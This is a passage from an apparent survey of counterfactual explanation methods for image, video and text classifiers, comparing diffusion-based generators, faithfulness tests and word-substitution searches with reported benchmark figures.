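Augustin and colleagues state that the projected direction always makes the target class more likely under the explained classifier. By their formula, this fails when the angle between the two gradients exceeds 90° + φ (120° with their setting), because ⟨*u*, *w*⟩ is then negative and *g* points the wrong way. This should rarely matter, since unrelated gradients in a space with many thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles.

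They chose 30° after trying angles from 1° to 50°. All the pictures made at 30° or more showed features of the target class, but those made at 15° or less often showed none. A wider cone would have relied more on the robust classifier, which is not the one being explained, so they kept the narrowest angle that worked.

Twenty machine-learning researchers compared DVCE with two other methods in 44 cases. One was the L1.5 search of Boreiko and colleagues. The other was Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method that uses the same diffusion model as DVCE. The DVCE team adapted it to make counterfactuals.

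| Share of pictures judged to have each property | DVCE | L1.5 search | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful features of the target class | 62.0% | 48.4% | 38.7% |
| Realistic | 34.7% | 24.6% | 52.2% |
| Subtle but understandable changes | 45.0% | 50.6% | 31.0% |

DVCE did best on meaningful features. Blended Diffusion's images looked more realistic, partly because it sometimes failed to make the change. In one case, it was supposed to turn a siamang, a kind of gibbon, into a gorilla but returned an almost untouched photograph, which 80% of participants called realistic and only 20% called meaningful.

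The study does not test the cone projection, because it used all three methods to explain a robust classifier, for which DVCE omits that step. For conventional classifiers, the evidence consists of example pictures, which do reveal plausible shortcuts. For the class "bee", DVCE generated flowers, which are often much larger than the bee in the training photographs. For "tiger cat", a kind of domestic cat, it generated tigers' faces, and the training photographs for this class include tigers.

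### Faster and more local edits

With the cone projection, DVCE took about five minutes on V100 graphics processors to produce six counterfactuals. Later work has focused on speed and on limiting changes to a small part of the image. FastDiME (2024) replaced DiME's full clean copies with one-step estimates but lost some quality. RCSB restricts the changes to a region chosen in advance.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, February 2026) also uses one-step estimates but chooses a new region at every step. It computes the classifier's gradient on the current clean estimate and selects the pixels where the gradient is largest, taking the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for most other tasks. Only these pixels can change in the noisy image, and the rest come from the original photograph with the right amount of noise added. A smaller mask, usually half the size, determines which changes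 appear in the clean estimate that goes to the classifier.

They added these parts one at a time, again on CelebA smiles, which shows what each contributes:

| Version | Flip rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| One-step estimate only | 55.2% | 95.76 |
| With gradients eight times as strong | 100% | 15.94 |
| With stronger gradients and a fixed mask | 99.7% | 4.21 |
| With stronger gradients and a new mask at each step | 100% | 0.71 |

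Stronger gradients alone changed every decision but damaged the images, and adding the changing mask repaired most of the damage. MaskDiME ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME and 2.5 times as fast as FastDiME, and used about a tenth as much graphics memory as ACE and RCSB. It can use a pretrained diffusion model.

In August 2026, a team including several of the same researchers introduced *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which argues that gradually removing noise forces a bad compromise. High noise levels allow large changes but no control over where they occur, while low levels allow control but little change. FiRe instead stays at one intermediate level. It mixes 60% of the image with 40% noise, then repeatedly adjusts this noisy version. After each adjustment, a different kind of generator, called Pixel Mean Flow, predicts the clean image in a single step.

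FiRe also keeps two masks. The first grows as the search goes on, so that a half-finished smile is not erased when the classifier's gradient moves elsewhere. The second has soft edges and controls what appears in the final picture. After the first update, the size of each adjustment is

$$\eta_k = \eta\,\frac{k}{K-1}\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{P - p_k}{P}\right)$$

where *k* counts the updates so far, *K* is the maximum number of updates (15), *p<sub>k</sub>* is the current probability of the target class and *P* is the probability at which the search stops (0.85). The adjustments grow if the search is taking a long time and shrink as it approaches the target. More than 99% of successful searches finished within ten updates.

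The noise level has to be chosen carefully. On a higher-resolution version of CelebA, raising the noise from 20% to 80% increased the share of decisions changed from 87.3% to 99.9%, but worsened FID from 1.98 to 12.6.

The two 2026 papers give the following results for CelebA smiles:

| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | Face similarity | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 4.89 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
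| ACE with L1 distance | 97.6% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 6.13 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.98 | 4.79 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 3.29 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| FiRe | 100% | 0.69 | 3.14 | 0.93 | 0.57 |

FiRe's pictures are only slightly more realistic than MaskDiME's on this task, and its COUT is much lower. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low COUT to the early stop, which returns the first picture that is good enough instead of pushing the classifier further. But their own tests suggest the masks matter more. On the higher-resolution faces, COUT fell from 0.88 to 0.68 when they added the masks, and only from 0.66 to 0.62 when they added the early stop.

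FiRe's clearer gain is speed. It made 1,000 counterfactuals in 6.37 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME on the same hardware. However, it needs its own generator for each data set, and training the one for CelebA took 20.4 hours on four GPUs. At these speeds, someone who already has a diffusion model that MaskDiME can use would have to make nearly 100,000 counterfactuals before FiRe saved time overall.

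FiRe also worked on a medical task, removing pacemakers from chest X-rays so that the classifier no longer detected them. FiRe and MaskDiME both had a flip rate of 100%, and FiRe's FID was 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME.

In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, ACE still had a better (lower) FID than the newer MaskDiME on street scenes (1.02 against 3.19).

### Changing concepts inside the generator

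In July 2026, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues took a different approach in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, building the classifier into the generator. The middle layer of their diffusion model predicts named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", and the rest of the model uses these predictions to remove the noise. A user makes a counterfactual by switching a concept on or off.

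At each step, the model estimates the noise twice, once with the user's concepts and once with the concepts it infers from the image. The method, C-VCE, then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{z} = (1+w)\,\hat{z}_{\text{chosen}} - w\,\hat{z}_{\text{inferred}}$$

The team set *w* = 3, so the result is four times the first estimate minus three times the second. A gradient-based mask confines the change to the relevant region. Outside that region, the method pulls the image back towards the original.

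Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE on CelebA smiles with a version of DVCE that works on compressed images. C-VCE's changes were 31% smaller by L1 distance, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its pictures, compared with 3.8% for the DVCE version. Its flip rate was slightly lower (97.9% against 99.8%), and realism was almost the same. They give no running time but acknowledge that C-VCE is much slower than generators that need only one pass.

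Unlike the other methods, C-VCE shows what the concepts inside its own generator mean, so a hospital could not simply attach it to a classifier already in use. It also depends heavily on which combinations of concepts are common in the training data. When the team asked for beards on women's faces, the DVCE variant changed the classifier's output in 74.8% of cases, often by adding unconvincing hair, while C-VCE did so in 1.3%. The team counts C-VCE's low rate as a strength because such faces are rare in CelebA, but it is a serious gap for someone who wants to know how a classifier treats bearded women.

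### From images to video

Explaining a video classifier is harder because the decisive feature may be a movement. Methods that add moderate noise and remove it again keep the overall layout of the original, so they can change textures but cannot easily make a person raise an arm instead of waving. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches over the generator's starting noise. The generator takes the first frame of the original video and a block of random noise, which together determine the video it produces. Changing the noise changes how the scene continues from that frame.

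The search has two stages:

1. It adjusts the noise until the generated video resembles the original.
2. It continues from there, following the gradient of the classifier's loss for the target class. An extra term keeps the colour statistics of each frame close to those of the original, but allows objects to move.

Both stages are necessary. Without the first, a counterfactual that turned a salute into a cheer also made the person step sideways for no reason. Picture quality dropped sharply when the second stage ran without its extra term. To save time, the second stage starts with one denoising step per video and gradually increases to 15.

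The method changed the output of an emotion classifier in 99% of cases. It also revealed an error in a classifier of human actions. Counterfactuals for "kicking" showed a person stepping backwards, with nobody kicking. Many training videos of kicks show two people, one stepping back to avoid the other's foot, and the classifier had apparently learned to recognise the step back.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with plain PGD on the emotion classifier:

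| Measure | Plain PGD | Search over the generator's noise |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 100% | 99% |
| Structural similarity to the original (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Perceptual difference from the original (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| FID (lower is better) | 0.68 | 19.03 |

PGD scores best on every measure, although its changes are noise from which a viewer can learn nothing. The measures give better scores to images that stay close to real ones, and an adversarial example is almost identical to a real image. Comparisons between image methods have the same weakness. A low FID and a high flip rate are good evidence only if someone has also checked that the changes are visible and make sense.

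### What the methods need in practice

All of these methods need a generator suited to the type of image. Faces are easy because they resemble one another and large collections are available. For street scenes, the ACE team trained a diffusion model on 10,000 images, using only the first quarter of the noise levels to save computation. Wang and colleagues had to fine-tune their video generator for each kind of video. A hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease may be unable to train a generator that draws the disease well, and its counterfactuals would then be poor however good the search was. DVCE also needs a robust classifier for the same classes.

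Counterfactuals are harder to generate for varied images. When ACE converted between zebras and sorrel horses on ImageNet, its flip rate was 47% with L1 distance and 81% with L2. The ACE team pointed out that the classifier also uses the background, and some counterfactuals added what looked like a stable behind the horse. On the same task, Guo and colleagues report flip rates of 0% for DiME, 57.8% for DVCE, 94.7% for RCSB and 99.7% for MaskDiME. RCSB's images were the most realistic, with an FID of 8.0 against 32.5 for MaskDiME. Guo and colleagues warn that classifier gradients are noisy when there are many classes, so MaskDiME may select the wrong region. DVCE can fail when the original looks nothing like the target class, and its images are sometimes blurry.

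Computation is now a small problem for images of faces but a large one for video. FiRe takes about 0.4 seconds per face, whereas a four-second video took Wang and colleagues around two hours on an A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. ACE needs a lot of memory because it stores all the denoising steps to compute the gradient through them.

Choosing the settings also takes people's time. A user of ACE has to choose the noise level, the number of denoising steps, the type and weight of the distance, and the threshold for the mask, and the ACE team used different values for different data sets. MaskDiME's gradient strength ranges from 6.5 on ImageNet to 14 on street scenes, and FiRe's first mask starts from 5% of the pixels for smiles but 20% for pacemakers. Settings that work on one data set can fail on a similar one. With its default settings for CelebA, DiME changed only 41% of decisions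 on the higher-resolution version of that data set, and it reached 97% only after the ACE team increased the weight on the classifier.

Researchers often choose these values by looking at the results. The ACE team set the distance weight by visual inspection, and Guo and colleagues chose the gradient strength in a similar way. This favours settings that produce convincing pictures, even though those pictures may misrepresent the classifier.

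## Whether the counterfactual shows what the classifier uses

A counterfactual can change the classifier's output and look realistic but still mislead people about what the classifier uses. A high flip rate shows only that the classifier gives the altered images the target output. Each altered image usually differs from its original in several ways, and the flip doesn't show which difference mattered.

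Suppose an X-ray classifier outputs "pneumonia" for an image and "healthy" for a counterfactual that removes both a cloudy patch in the lung and a marker the scanner printed in the corner. Either change could explain the new output, though a doctor would naturally attribute it to the patch. An engineer can check by restoring each feature separately and running the classifier again. If restoring only the marker returns the output to "pneumonia" and restoring only the patch leaves it at "healthy", the classifier was using the marker. The flip rate doesn't show this, because the counterfactual changes the output whichever feature the classifier uses.

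### What the generator adds and removes

The common way to keep counterfactuals realistic is to put a generator in front of the classifier, as *LeapFactual* (2025) describes. The search then looks for a change that alters the output of the two networks combined. With a filter *F*, as in ACE, and a target-class score *Z<sub>t</sub>*, it follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{x'}\, Z_t\big(F(x')\big) = J_F(x')^{\top}\,\nabla Z_t\big(F(x')\big)$$

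Here *J<sub>F</sub>* lists how fast each pixel of the filtered image changes with each pixel of the unfiltered one. If the filter erases a change, the search cannot use it, however sensitive the classifier is to it. The search also benefits from anything the filter adds to a change.

The earlier example of cats and dogs shows how misleading this can be. The classifier's score is shape + 1000 × grain, so a typical cat, with a shape of 1 and a grain of 0.1, scores 101. Suppose a filter has learned that the two measurements go together and always resets grain to a tenth of shape. The score is then 101 × shape, so the search changes only shape. When it lowers shape to −0.1, the filter lowers grain to −0.01, and the score falls to −10.1, which means "dog". A viewer sees only the new shape, which accounts for 1.1 of the 111.1 points lost. With its original grain, the animal would score 99.9 and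 still be classified as a "cat".

*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that uses a generative adversarial network to turn healthy-looking brain scans into ones that a classifier labels as showing a tumour. The method changed the classifier's output for most scans, but the resulting images resembled one another much more closely than the original scans did, so they explain little about any one patient's scan. The paper concludes that the generator had learned a shortcut of its own, perhaps made worse by shortcuts in the classifier.

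A text-guided generator can add even more to the counterfactual that doesn't come from the classifier. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) starts from a written description of the photograph and replaces the original class with the target, so "a dog at the beach" becomes "a cat at the beach". It then adjusts the generator's inputs until the classifier is confident and the picture is close to the original. The generator therefore draws a cat before the classifier has any influence. Wang and colleagues criticise this because the result also reflects what the generator has learned about the class. They used a fixed prompt that names no class for their video counterfactuals. However, they fine-tuned the generator for human actions on the classifier's own training videos, so it could still add movements that often occur together in those videos.

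A filter can also remove too little. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) points out that an image can stay within the generator's learned range of realistic images, change the classifier's prediction and still be an adversarial example. It lists ACE, DiME and FastDiME among the methods with no safeguard against this.

*GRAIL* (2026) explains time-series classifiers by regenerating parts of a series to find out which ones matter. It warns that a more powerful generator can raise the measured faithfulness of an explanation while making the measure less meaningful. Its own generator was poorly calibrated on the kinds of data where its explanations scored as most faithful, so a good faithfulness score was weak evidence of a good generator.

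### What a helper classifier adds

DVCE uses a robust classifier to help explain one that is not robust. Augustin and colleagues chose a 30° cone, so a projected step of length 1 moves about 0.87 along the explained classifier's gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it, in a direction taken from the robust classifier. The robust classifier therefore supplies a quarter of the step's squared length.

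The helper's share of what people see is probably larger. The gradient of a classifier that isn't robust looks like noise, and the diffusion model removes noise. If the diffusion model kept a tenth of the explained classifier's part and nine tenths of the helper's, 0.087 and 0.45 would remain, and the helper would supply 96% of the squared length. These proportions are invented, but the earlier tests with narrower cones also suggest that the helper's share is larger. At 15°, where the helper's part shrinks to 0.26, features of the target class were often missing.

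The projection also happens in most cases. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) measured the angle between the two gradients at 100 steps for each of 100 images, and 97.73% of the pairs were more than 60° apart. They concluded that DVCE's changes can't be attributed to the explained classifier alone. Since the explained classifier gives most of the finished images the target output, DVCE shows features that this classifier accepts as signs of the class, though the helper may have determined which ones appear.

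### What masks and penalties hide

Masks and distance penalties make a counterfactual easier to read by removing changes, some of which may have affected the classifier's output. Suppose a search darkens 100,000 background pixels by 0.01 each and changes 100 pixels around a mouth by 0.5 each, and the classifier gives every pixel equal weight. The background then accounts for 1,000 of the 1,050 units of change, or about 95%. A mask like ACE's, which keeps only areas where the change exceeds 15% of the largest one, would restore the original background and keep only the changes around the mouth.

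The masked picture may no longer flip the output, which would lower the flip rate. But a user can then strengthen the search until changing the mouth alone flips the output. The resulting counterfactual would correctly show that a large change to the mouth can flip the output, but not that the classifier is far more sensitive to a uniform change in the background.

In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately keep some changes out of the counterfactual. They train an autoencoder to split the classifier's internal representation of an image into factors that cause the label and "spurious" ones that merely accompany it. They then train an auxiliary classifier to predict the label from the spurious factors. During a PGD search through a diffusion filter, they penalize changes that alter the auxiliary classifier's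 output. They then use a mask to restore parts of the original image.

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the explained model may rely on spurious factors, but argue that changing them rarely gives a meaningful or actionable explanation. In their example of a driving system, changing a traffic sign's shape is far less informative than changing its content. This is reasonable if the aim is to show what ought to change the decision, but it is a poor way to debug a classifier that relies on the sign's shape, because an engineer would see the content change and wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the content. Such a penalty is designed to discourage changes to features like the watermark that Boreiko and colleagues found influencing "Granny Smith" predictions.

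### One explanation out of many

Even a counterfactual without these distortions is only one of many. If changing any one of ten features is enough to flip a classifier's decision, and combining the changes still flips it, there are 1,023 valid combinations. A search that minimises distance returns the one closest to the original input, which changes a single feature, and the person who receives it may think the other nine don't matter.

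*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls for a set of counterfactuals for each image that together reveal all the features the model uses, ideally with one concept changed in each. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) criticise fast methods that move every image in a single direction for each classifier. In the celebrity photographs of CelebA, blond hair often goes with being female and wearing heavy make-up, so an edit of this kind can change hair colour and apparent gender together. The result then doesn't show which change the classifier responded to.

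Bender and colleagues' own method, DiDAE, uses a pretrained image network to turn the photograph into a code. It then changes one component of the code at a time, and a diffusion decoder turns each changed code into an image. The method needs no gradients, and they report that it runs up to 2,000 times as fast as the leading gradient-based methods.

Researchers have rarely examined sets of counterfactuals, partly because generating them takes a lot of computation. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, generated 92,400 images to test DVCE's design, which took about two days on four A100 processors. They didn't have the computing time to also measure how much several counterfactuals for the same photograph differed, because each one needed another complete run.

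### Models built to mislead

When many counterfactuals exist, whoever trains the model can influence which one the search finds. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows how a dishonest lender could exploit this. A gradient search moves step by step from the applicant's real features, so a small difference at the start can lead it to a very different end point. Slack and colleagues trained models for which the search finds equally demanding advice for two groups when it starts from unaltered applications, but much easier advice when the applications contain one particular small change.

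The lender could tell favoured applicants about that change and keep it secret from everyone else. An auditor who compared the advice given to the two groups would see nothing unfair. In experiments on loan data and violent-crime data, the change made the alterations needed for a favourable outcome up to 20 times smaller for some groups.

Both the demanding and the easy counterfactuals get the target output, so the flip rate can't be used to detect the manipulation. An auditor is more likely to detect it by repeating each search from several slightly different starting points and with other algorithms, then checking whether the required change becomes much smaller. This requires access to the model, which the applicants usually don't have.

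### Tests with a known answer

A direct test of faithfulness uses a classifier whose reasons are known. For example, a developer could add a small square to every training image of one animal and train a classifier on the result. If adding the square to other images makes the classifier predict that animal, the classifier uses the square. A faithful method should then add or remove the square, not just change the animal. A generator trained on images without squares may be unable to draw them, so the test should use the training data that the generator would have in practice.

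In October 2026, Bender and colleagues ran a similar test on a classifier that separates railway freight cars from passenger cars. Other researchers had already reported graffiti as a spurious cue for freight cars. Bender's team took a public list of 6,144 directions in an image network's code and ranked them by how many edits both flipped the real classifier's prediction and demonstrably changed the intended component.

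Graffiti ranked near the top. A direction labelled "tracks", which nobody had reported before, ranked just above it with 40 verified flips. The pictures showed that this label was too broad, because the classifier responded to a central view down a receding track and not to rails in general. The "trains" direction was the most active in these photographs, but it does not help explain how the classifier tells the two classes apart.

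One round of training on the "tracks" counterfactuals raised the average accuracy across combinations of class and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. This supports the finding that the classifier used the tracks. Recovering one known shortcut is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many others the ranking missed. Checking that the intended component changed also doesn't guarantee that the decoder changed nothing else.

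Wang and colleagues built a synthetic set of videos in which a single object moves up, down, left or right. No single frame reveals the class, so a correct counterfactual has to change the movement. Their counterfactuals did this for a classifier with 100% accuracy. However, fine-tuning the generator on the same videos made the test easier, because they show little besides objects moving in these four directions.

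Real photographs provide another check. The counterfactuals that Farid and colleagues made for misclassified images suggested that a standard network, ResNet-50, fails on young bald eagles because their heads have not yet turned white. Others suggested that it mistakes painted wooden spoons for maracas and closed-toe sandals for running shoes. For each error, the team found 50 new photographs online:

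| Suspected error | Share of new photographs misclassified | Reduction on held-out photographs after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Young bald eagles | 88% | 40% |
| Painted wooden spoons | 74% | 32% |
| Closed-toe sandals | 48% | 16% |

The errors are real, not products of the image generator. But the photographs don't isolate the cause, because young eagles differ from adults in more than head colour. Comparing two versions of the same photograph that differ only in the head would give stronger evidence.

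### Classifiers with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing about leopards, so if an explanation method still draws a recognisable leopard for it, the leopard must come from something other than learned weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this kind of test for maps that highlight the important pixels in an image. It found that judging explanations by eye can favour methods whose pictures are compelling but insensitive to the model.

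*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the test to a method that edits photographs to strengthen whatever a network responds to. With the trained network, the edits made a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, look more like the targeted bird. As the researchers randomised more of the network's layers, the edits shifted towards seemingly random targets and eventually stopped changing the picture.

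Väth and colleagues applied it to DVCE, using 300 photographs and closely related target classes, such as "leopard" for a cheetah. They ran other trained classifiers on the results, then repeated the experiment without the robust helper classifier. The table omits the helper's predictions because it was used to create the images.

| Classifier being explained | Flip rate with helper | Other classifiers see the target class | Flip rate without helper | Other classifiers see the target class |
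|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99% | 38–43% | 98% | 6–10% |
| U-Net trained on noisy images | 99% | 48–57% | 95% | 21–30% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 36–54% | 83% | 5–20% |
| Swin | 90% | 41–64% | 71% | 6–28% |
| SimCLR | 45% | 7–17% | 57% | 1–3% |
| Network with random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0% | 0–4% |

The random network never classified an altered image as the target class, but other classifiers assigned that class to 14–23% of the altered images. Without the helper, they assigned it to almost none. The helper had therefore added features of the target class that the random network had never learned.

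Väth and colleagues recommend discarding any image that doesn't flip the explained classifier. That would remove all the random network's images, but it doesn't show how much the helper contributed for trained classifiers. Adding the helper raised other classifiers' recognition of the target by 30 to 35 points for ConvNeXt and by 14 to 21 points for the random network, which contributed nothing itself. Väth and colleagues treat the increase for trained classifiers as evidence that the helper prevents adversarial examples. The helper does make the images more recognisable, but it probably also supplies part of what people recognise.

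Agreement from other classifiers does not measure faithfulness. As Väth and colleagues note, low agreement may mean that the explained classifier relies on features that are irrelevant to the class, which a good explanation should reveal.

A method could also pass a randomisation test and still misrepresent which features a trained classifier uses. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) describes an earlier attack-based method that highlights important areas of an image. As the researchers randomised the network's layers, starting from the output layer, the highlights spread from the relevant objects to other objects and textured areas, then mostly vanished. This shows only that the highlights depend on the network's weights.

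### Two classifiers that differ

Comparing two trained classifiers gets round part of the problem with generators. If one generator draws the images for both, and the classifiers respond differently to the same image, the difference must come from the classifiers. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein searched for such images directly by maximising

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x)$$

where *p<sub>f</sub>* and *p<sub>g</sub>* are the two classifiers' confidence in the same class *y*.

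They first compared a robust classifier with a standard one, because earlier research had found that robust classifiers rely more on shape and less on texture. For an ordinary generated picture of a cabbage, the robust classifier's confidence was 0.57 and the standard one's was 0.95. After the search, the robust classifier's confidence rose to 0.82 and the standard one's fell to 0.00. The picture still had a cabbage's shape, but its surface had become smooth and cartoon-like, as expected from the earlier research.

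The same search revealed errors in CLIP, a model that classifies a photograph by comparing it with the text of each class name. It labelled waffles as "waffle iron" and a spoon on a wooden table as "wooden spoon". The team then looked for real photographs with the same content. On two photographs of waffles, CLIP's confidence in "waffle iron" was 1.00, while a ConvNeXt classifier's was 0.18 and 0.02. The real photographs matter because an optimised image might contain an adversarial pattern that fools only one of the classifiers. Two photographs confirm that the error exists but do not show how common it is.

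Researchers could test a counterfactual method in the same way, by running it with identical settings on two classifiers known to use different features. If the pictures are the same, the generator or the helper probably determined them.

### Comparing a counterfactual with what the model has learned

These tests judge a method as a whole. ECCCo, the method that Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues designed for faithfulness, comes with a measure for individual counterfactuals. It uses the classifier itself as a generator. Starting from random values, it repeatedly raises the target class's score and adds some noise:

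$$x_{j+1} = x_j + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla Z_t(x_j) + \epsilon\, r_j$$

Here ε sets the size of the step, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is fresh random noise. The noise keeps the search from settling on a single best input, so many runs produce a varied sample of inputs that the model itself treats as typical of the class. With *n* such samples, *x̂*<sub>1</sub> to *x̂<sub>n</sub>*, the unfaithfulness of a counterfactual *x′* is its average distance from them:

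$$U(x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(x', \hat x_i)$$

Replacing the samples with real examples of the target class gives a matching measure of implausibility. A counterfactual can score well on one measure and badly on the other. ECCCo's search adds a term that draws the counterfactual towards inputs that are typical under the model, and another that discourages inputs on which the classifier is uncertain.

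Altmeyer and colleagues' main finding is that ECCCo produces plausible counterfactuals if and only if the model has learned plausible features. Ensembles did well, as did joint energy-based models, which learn to generate data as well as classify it. Other methods can produce plausible counterfactuals even for models that also accept absurd ones. In the earlier example of a 9, the realistic 7 made with an image generator therefore did not prove that the classifier had learned what a 7 looks like.

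The measure has a weakness when the model is an ordinary classifier. Such a classifier turns its scores into probabilities by

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{Z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same quantity *h*(*x*) to every class's score multiplies the numerator and denominator of each class's probability by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The samples change, however, because they depend only on the target class's score. The measure can therefore give the same counterfactual different faithfulness scores for two classifiers whose outputs are identical on every image. Ordinary training does little to determine *h*. The measure is easier to interpret for a joint energy-based model, because its training also fits the scores to the data.

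### Building counterfactuals without a generator

In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues proposed removing the generator altogether. They argue that a method which explains one black box with another makes it hard to tell which of the two produced the result. Their method turns an image classified as healthy into one classified as diseased, using only pixel values from other images and the classifier's responses:

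1. It finds the most similar image that the classifier labels as diseased.
2. It looks up a small set of pixels in that image that is enough to get the "diseased" output when a mask covers everything else. The stricter version also requires that covering these pixels changes the output. A separate tool, ReX, finds these sets in advance by covering parts of each image and running the classifier again.
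3. It places a rectangle on the healthy image, centred where those pixels were, and moves the values inside it step by step towards theirs.
4. If the output doesn't change, it tries a larger rectangle. If it does, the method smooths the edges.

A user can also choose the location, for example to test whether changing a particular part of the brain is enough to alter the output. Kelly and colleagues don't require the result to look like real disease. If a small change that no doctor would call a tumour makes the classifier output "tumour", they want the person checking the model to see it.

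The tests used 560 brain scans and 277 images of skin lesions. With the stricter pixel sets, the method found a counterfactual within a perceptual distance of 0.25 for 85% of the brain scans, and within 0.48 for 67% of the skin images. It did better than a diffusion method and a generative adversarial network when only small changes counted. When large changes were allowed, both of those flipped more outputs on the skin images, but they altered the original images substantially.

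Removing the generator avoids its biases, but the design introduces others. The rectangle goes where another patient's abnormality was, and its edges might influence the classifier. The published algorithm smooths the edges after checking the output, so a user should run the classifier again on the finished image. The method also needs varied examples of disease to borrow from. The experiments measured how often the output changed and how close the images stayed to the originals, but did not test the method on a known shortcut. Kelly and colleagues have yet to test whether clinicians find the images useful.

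### Building counterfactuals without the classifier

He and Gori's *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (August 2026) instead leaves out the classifier. They object that when a classifier guides the search, its biases and shortcuts end up in the counterfactual. Their method learns from two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and splits the generator's code for each image into a part common to both sets and a part specific to its own set. Swapping the specific parts between a scan with a tumour and one without removes the tumour from the first and adds one to the second.

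Two extra networks help keep the parts separate during training. One predicts which set an image belongs to from its common part, and the other predicts the specific part from the common part. The method is trained to make both predictions fail. A classifier gave 93.9% of the swapped images the intended label when the method used both networks, but only 53.5% when it used neither.

He and Gori compared the finished method with ACE on brain scans:

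| Measure | He and Gori's method | ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate when adding a tumour | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Flip rate when removing a tumour | 91.4% | 89.5% |
| FID when adding a tumour | 27.5 | 38.6 |
| FID when removing a tumour | 37.5 | 39.4 |
| Seconds per image | 0.25 | 21.4 |

The pictures are more realistic and much faster to make, but they show the difference between two collections of scans. The method would return the same picture for every classifier, including one with random weights. He and Gori consider their counterfactuals' lower sensitivity to a classifier's biases an advantage, but an explanation of the classifier should reveal those biases.

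The images can still serve as test inputs. A flip rate of 95.3% shows that this classifier nearly always responds to what the swap adds, but that may not be the tumour itself. If most of the scans with tumours had come from one type of scanner, the swap might also transfer that scanner's typical contrast, and the classifier might be using only the contrast. He and Gori acknowledge that images alone cannot identify the true underlying factors without strong assumptions.

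## Counterfactuals for text and language models

A search for a counterfactual image can brighten a pixel in small steps and check the score after each one. A search for counterfactual text can't change a word this way, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". Text classifiers and language models turn each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and an engineer can compute the gradient of a score with respect to those numbers. But only a few of the possible lists correspond to words.

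Suppose "good" has the embedding (0.8, 0.3) and "bad" has (−0.7, 0.2). A small gradient step might move "good" to (0.78, 0.29), which is not the embedding of any word. Rounding to the nearest word gives "good" again, so the search makes no progress. A larger step might reach another word, but the gradient reliably predicts changes in the score only near the starting point.

Trying every edit isn't practical either. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 200,000 ways to replace one word in a 20-word review and about 19 billion ways to replace two. Search methods therefore first work out which words are worth changing.

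### Searching over words

The usual search has four steps:

1. Hide each word in turn and rank the words by how much the score changes.
2. Replace the highest-ranked word with several candidates, taken from a list of synonyms or from a language model that fills gaps.
3. Run the classifier on each edited text.
4. If no edit flips the output, change more words. Of the edits that do flip it, keep the shortest.

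Suppose a classifier gives the review "The plot is slow but the acting is wonderful" a 90% probability of being positive. Hiding "acting" lowers this to 86%, while hiding "wonderful" lowers it to 55%, so the search starts with "wonderful". These figures and those in the table are invented.

| Replacement for "wonderful" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| superb | 93% |
| wondrous | 45% |
| dreadful | 3% |

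Two of the replacements flip the output by changing a single word. An attacker would choose "wondrous" because the review stays positive while the classifier's output becomes wrong. "Dreadful" is useless for an attack because the classifier is right to change its output, but it makes a clear counterfactual explanation. An engineer would want to see both, since "wondrous" shows that the classifier mishandles a rare synonym.

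*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) uses the same swap of "wonderful" for "wondrous" to illustrate how these attacks rank and replace words. The attack in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) accepts a synonym only if the edited text stays similar enough in meaning to the original. Ranking the words makes this attack much more effective. When the researchers picked words at random instead, BERT, a widely used language model, had more than 45% higher accuracy under attack on all three data sets.

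However, attacks often fail to preserve meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) combined human judgements of individual substitutions with a probabilistic analysis of four attack methods. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks changed the meaning of the text. When the meaning changes, the classifier's new output may be correct.

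### MiCE and Polyjuice

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) adapts this kind of search to generate explanations. MiCE still uses the classifier's gradient, but only to choose where to edit. A separate language model, the editor, chooses the new words.

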